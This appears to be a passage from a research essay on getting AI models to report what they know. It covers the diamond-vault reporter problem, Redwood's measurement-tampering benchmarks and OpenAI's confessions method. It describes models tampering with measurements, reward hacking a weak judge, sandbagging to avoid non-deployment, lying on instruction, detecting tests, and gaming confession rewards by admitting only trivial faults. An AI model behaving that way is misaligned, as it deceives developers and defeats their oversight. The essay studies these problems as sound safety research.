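One proposal is to collect cases that would fool an observer. A person operates the vault, tries to trick the people watching, and then supplies the labels. A reporter that copies the observers would get these cases wrong. But a reporter that reasoned like a very careful person, checking for every trick a human might think of, would get them right and still miss tampering that relied on physics no human understands.

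The other main proposals either improve the labellers' knowledge or penalise some property of the human simulator:

| Proposal | Why it might work | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Give labellers AI assistants that do science for them | Labels would cover subtler tampering | Training a network may uncover facts more cheaply than assistants can explain them |
| Have people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best | People would know what the predictor knows | That model may contain nothing recognisable as a diamond |
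| Penalise complex reporters | Simulating a person requires a whole model of human reasoning | Translation gets more complex as the predictor grows |
| Penalise slow reporters | A translator can reuse the predictor's work | Human-style reasoning may be quick enough in the training cases |
| Penalise reliance on late steps of the prediction | A simulator needs the finished video | What people will believe may be settled before what happens |
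| Penalise reporters that work with many predictors | A simulator needs only the video, which any predictor supplies | A simulator could recognise one predictor and give nonsense for the rest |
| Penalise inconsistent answers across cases | A simulator reports tampering only where people could see it | A reporter could learn to look consistent |

The complexity penalty shows why size matters. Training would minimise:

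L = error + λ × complexity

Both reporters have zero error on correct labels, so the complexity penalty selects the simpler one. Suppose, in invented units, that simulating a person always has a complexity of 100. Translating from a small predictor might have a complexity of 20, so the penalty would select the translator. Translating from a predictor that represents the room atom by atom might have a complexity of 200, so the penalty would select the simulator.

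The objection about late steps applies, for example, when a thief rigs the camera to always show the diamond and only then decides whether to steal it. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe. A reporter that stops there to save computation will report that the diamond is safe before the predictor has worked out whether the theft takes place.

Christiano and colleagues found the speed penalty more promising than the earlier proposals because well-chosen training cases might make simulation too slow. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists.

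### Several sensors for one outcome

Two years later, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, turned the vault example into an experiment. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, they built four datasets for detecting measurement tampering, in which a system makes several measurements look good without achieving the outcome they were meant to measure.

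The simplest consists of short Python programs that start with a diamond in a list called the vault. Lines labelled "protector" and "robber" then change the list. The three measurements are the greatest shine and the greatest hardness of any object in the vault, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". A program can remove the diamond, leave an equally hard rock and overwrite the code for the other two measurements.

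The researchers trained a language model to predict each measurement and whether all three would be positive. They gave it 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements always matched the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 40% of the untrusted programs, all three measurements were positive and the diamond was there (real positives). In another 10%, all three were positive but the diamond was gone (fake positives). The task was to score the real positives above the fake ones without training on true labels for the untrusted programs.

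A second dataset contains stories about an AI that must earn a certain profit. An auditor checks the bank's website, phones the bank and analyses the transactions, and in some stories the AI plans to fake all three. The third dataset uses edited texts, and the fourth uses programs that may pass their tests without being correct.

Fitting a probe only on trusted examples is close to the simple strategy in the vault argument. In those examples, "the profit is real" and "every check is positive" have identical labels. On the stories, this probe's AUC was well below 0.5, so it tended to rank faked profits above real ones. The danger that Christiano and colleagues described can therefore occur in practice, at least in artificial data.

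A better technique used disagreement between measurements. If a robber removes the diamond but fools only two of the three sensors, the conflicting readings reveal the tampering. About 3,000 of the untrusted vault programs had mixed readings. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish these cases from trusted ones, then applied it where all the readings were positive, because they expected successful tampering to resemble failed tampering.

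This depends on tampering sometimes failing. If a thief has an independent 80% chance of fooling each of three sensors, then out of 1,000 thefts, about 512 would fool all three, 480 would produce conflicting readings, and 8 would fool none. With a 99% chance per sensor, only about 30 would produce conflicting readings. If the thief swaps the whole vault for a replica that fools every sensor at once, the readings never conflict.

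The probe did best on the stories, though it was far from perfect, and it also beat the simple baselines on the edited texts. On the vault programs, four techniques beat the baselines. The paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a probe trained on the true labels. Its results section says none came close, but its discussion says some almost matched it. The researchers used the true labels to choose which techniques to feature, which may make the results look slightly better than they are.

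No technique beat the baselines on the programs with tests. A function that passes some tests and fails others is usually just wrong, so mixed results are not a sign of tampering. The language model also predicted individual test results poorly (an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.97 for the vault measurements), and even training on true labels gave weak results. The first premise of the vault argument may have failed, because a readout cannot recover knowledge that the model lacks.

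The datasets were fixed, and nobody trained a model to evade the detectors. Roger and colleagues recommend testing the detectors against such training next. A detector that works on existing examples could become less reliable once a model earns more reward by evading it.

### A report with its own reward

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an extra output called a "confession". After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a request, a further message prompts it to write this report, which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty. That score does not affect the reward for the answer, so training does not penalize the model for admitting a fault.

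OpenAI tested the method on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as cheating on tests or inventing facts. On average, the probability that the model broke its instructions and then did not confess was 4.4%. By OpenAI's definition, this appears to be a share of all test cases, not just those with misbehaviour. The model would then have left 8.8% of its misbehaviour unreported if it misbehaved in half the cases, or 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth of them.

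OpenAI attributes most of the missed cases to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not detected its own mistake. Separating the rewards does not help with these errors. For example, if a chatbot miscalculates a drug dose and has no internal sign of the mistake, its extra output cannot report it.

In the most informative experiment, the chatbot had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. A weaker model that was bad at counting judged both the letter and the confession. The chatbot learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the judge increasingly accepted these letters. But the confessions became more accurate, and by the end of training they admitted nearly all the failures.

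Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this by comparing the chances of earning the confession reward. Training favours honesty when:

P(judge accepts an honest admission) > P(judge accepts a false denial)

Pointing to a sentence that breaks a difficult word limit is much easier than meeting the limit, and even a poor judge can check one sentence. A false denial might fool the judge half the time, so admitting the violation is the better strategy if the judge accepts admissions more often than that.

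Confessing can also be less likely to succeed than keeping quiet. In a comment under the post by Barak and colleagues, a reader considers subtle tampering that the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing. If the chatbot confesses, the judge has a 5% chance of misunderstanding the explanation and marking it as inaccurate. Confessing would then succeed 95% of the time, and keeping quiet 99.9% of the time. The reader suggests that a chatbot might earn the highest score by admitting a few trivial faults instead.

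The team replied that they were exploring judges with more computing power and a heavy penalty for leaving tampering out. The penalty in this example would have to be very heavy. If an accepted report earns 1 point, a rejected one earns 0 and a detected omission costs F points, then confessing is better only if:

0.95 > 0.999 − 0.001 F

F must therefore exceed 49. For tampering that the judge could never detect, no penalty would be enough.

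Other readers connected confessions to the vault. Whenever the judge knows no more than a person reading the transcript, a model would earn the reward by confessing what that person would conclude. The word-count experiment does not answer this objection, because a person reading the transcript can count the words.

### What training changed

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions from before and after a newer round of training. A judge that knew which misbehaviour to look for sorted them into five categories, from clear admission to explicit denial. When the model had misbehaved, training made its confessions more likely to state that this had broken an instruction and less likely to express uncertainty. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well.

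That improvement could mean that training removed a tendency to conceal faults, or only that it made the reports more thorough, so they mentioned more of them. To tell which, researchers would need a test in which the untrained model has the relevant information but reliably leaves it out.

Confessions seemed to get worse on one test, which measured sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). The model read that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, the confession disclosed that the model had submitted wrong answers, but not that it had done so to stay below the limit. A user would therefore not learn the reason for the wrong answers, which is the information that extra targets are supposed to supply.

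Barak and colleagues also warn that a confession may cover what developers thought to ask about but miss what they didn't. Its fixed structure focuses on instructions, so it still partly depends on someone having named the relevant variable, which is the third premise of the argument for extra targets. The model's written reasoning has no such structure and may reveal something unexpected. In tests of whether monitors could detect influences such as a hint, they often did worse with confessions than with the reasoning, although the researchers consider those tests a poor match for confessions.

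### Honest reporting in newer models

Written reasoning has since become less dependable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on their written reasoning. Confessions are one candidate, since they also worked when the model answered without written reasoning.

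Some recent tests measure how accurate a model's reports are. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that the model's summaries of its coding work were dishonest in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. But not every kind of honesty has improved steadily. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to lie. That could affect confessions if an operator also instructs the model to hide a fault.

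Asking models to predict their own behaviour works much less well. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) described situations to models and asked how they would act. Their direct answers had a correlation of 0.04 with their actual behaviour and understated harmful behaviour. Asking how AI assistants in general would act gave a correlation of 0.16, so any information in the direct answers may not have been specific to the model. The models were forecasting their behaviour rather than reporting on a finished answer, but the results show that a fluent self-description can contain almost no information about the model giving it.

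### Evidence from outside the report

In the vault example, there is no independent evidence of the hidden theft because, by assumption, people cannot find out what happened. The proposed penalties are meant to make training favour the direct translator without anyone checking its answers in such cases. Measurement tampering leaves some evidence when the sensors disagree, but that evidence becomes scarce as tampering improves.

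Confessions are useful as evidence mainly when they contain an admission, because that gives developers something specific to investigate. For example, if a report says that the chatbot edited a test to make it pass, a developer can open the test and look. A report that nothing went wrong is only weak reassurance, since checking it may be as hard as checking the original answer.

Researchers can test a model's reports that it didn't cheat by planting opportunities to cheat that they know about but the judge would probably miss. Readers of the confessions post also suggested this. The test separates the truth from what the judge would believe, much as moving the coin in CoinRun separates the coin from the end of the level. But people can plant only the tricks they can think of, and the human operator in the vault example has the same limit.

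A model may also behave differently if it detects a test. Apollo Research, a safety lab quoted in Transformer, said that GPT-6 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations and that its low rates of misbehaviour were therefore not substantial evidence about its alignment. The same doubt would apply to low rates of false reporting on planted cases.

Ordinary use avoids most of that problem. Developers could pick clean reports at random and investigate the answers behind them with more time and better tools than the judge had. If they checked 300 and found no hidden fault, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of clean reports hid a fault that their investigation could detect. The figure would not cover a theft that fooled the investigators as well as the judge.
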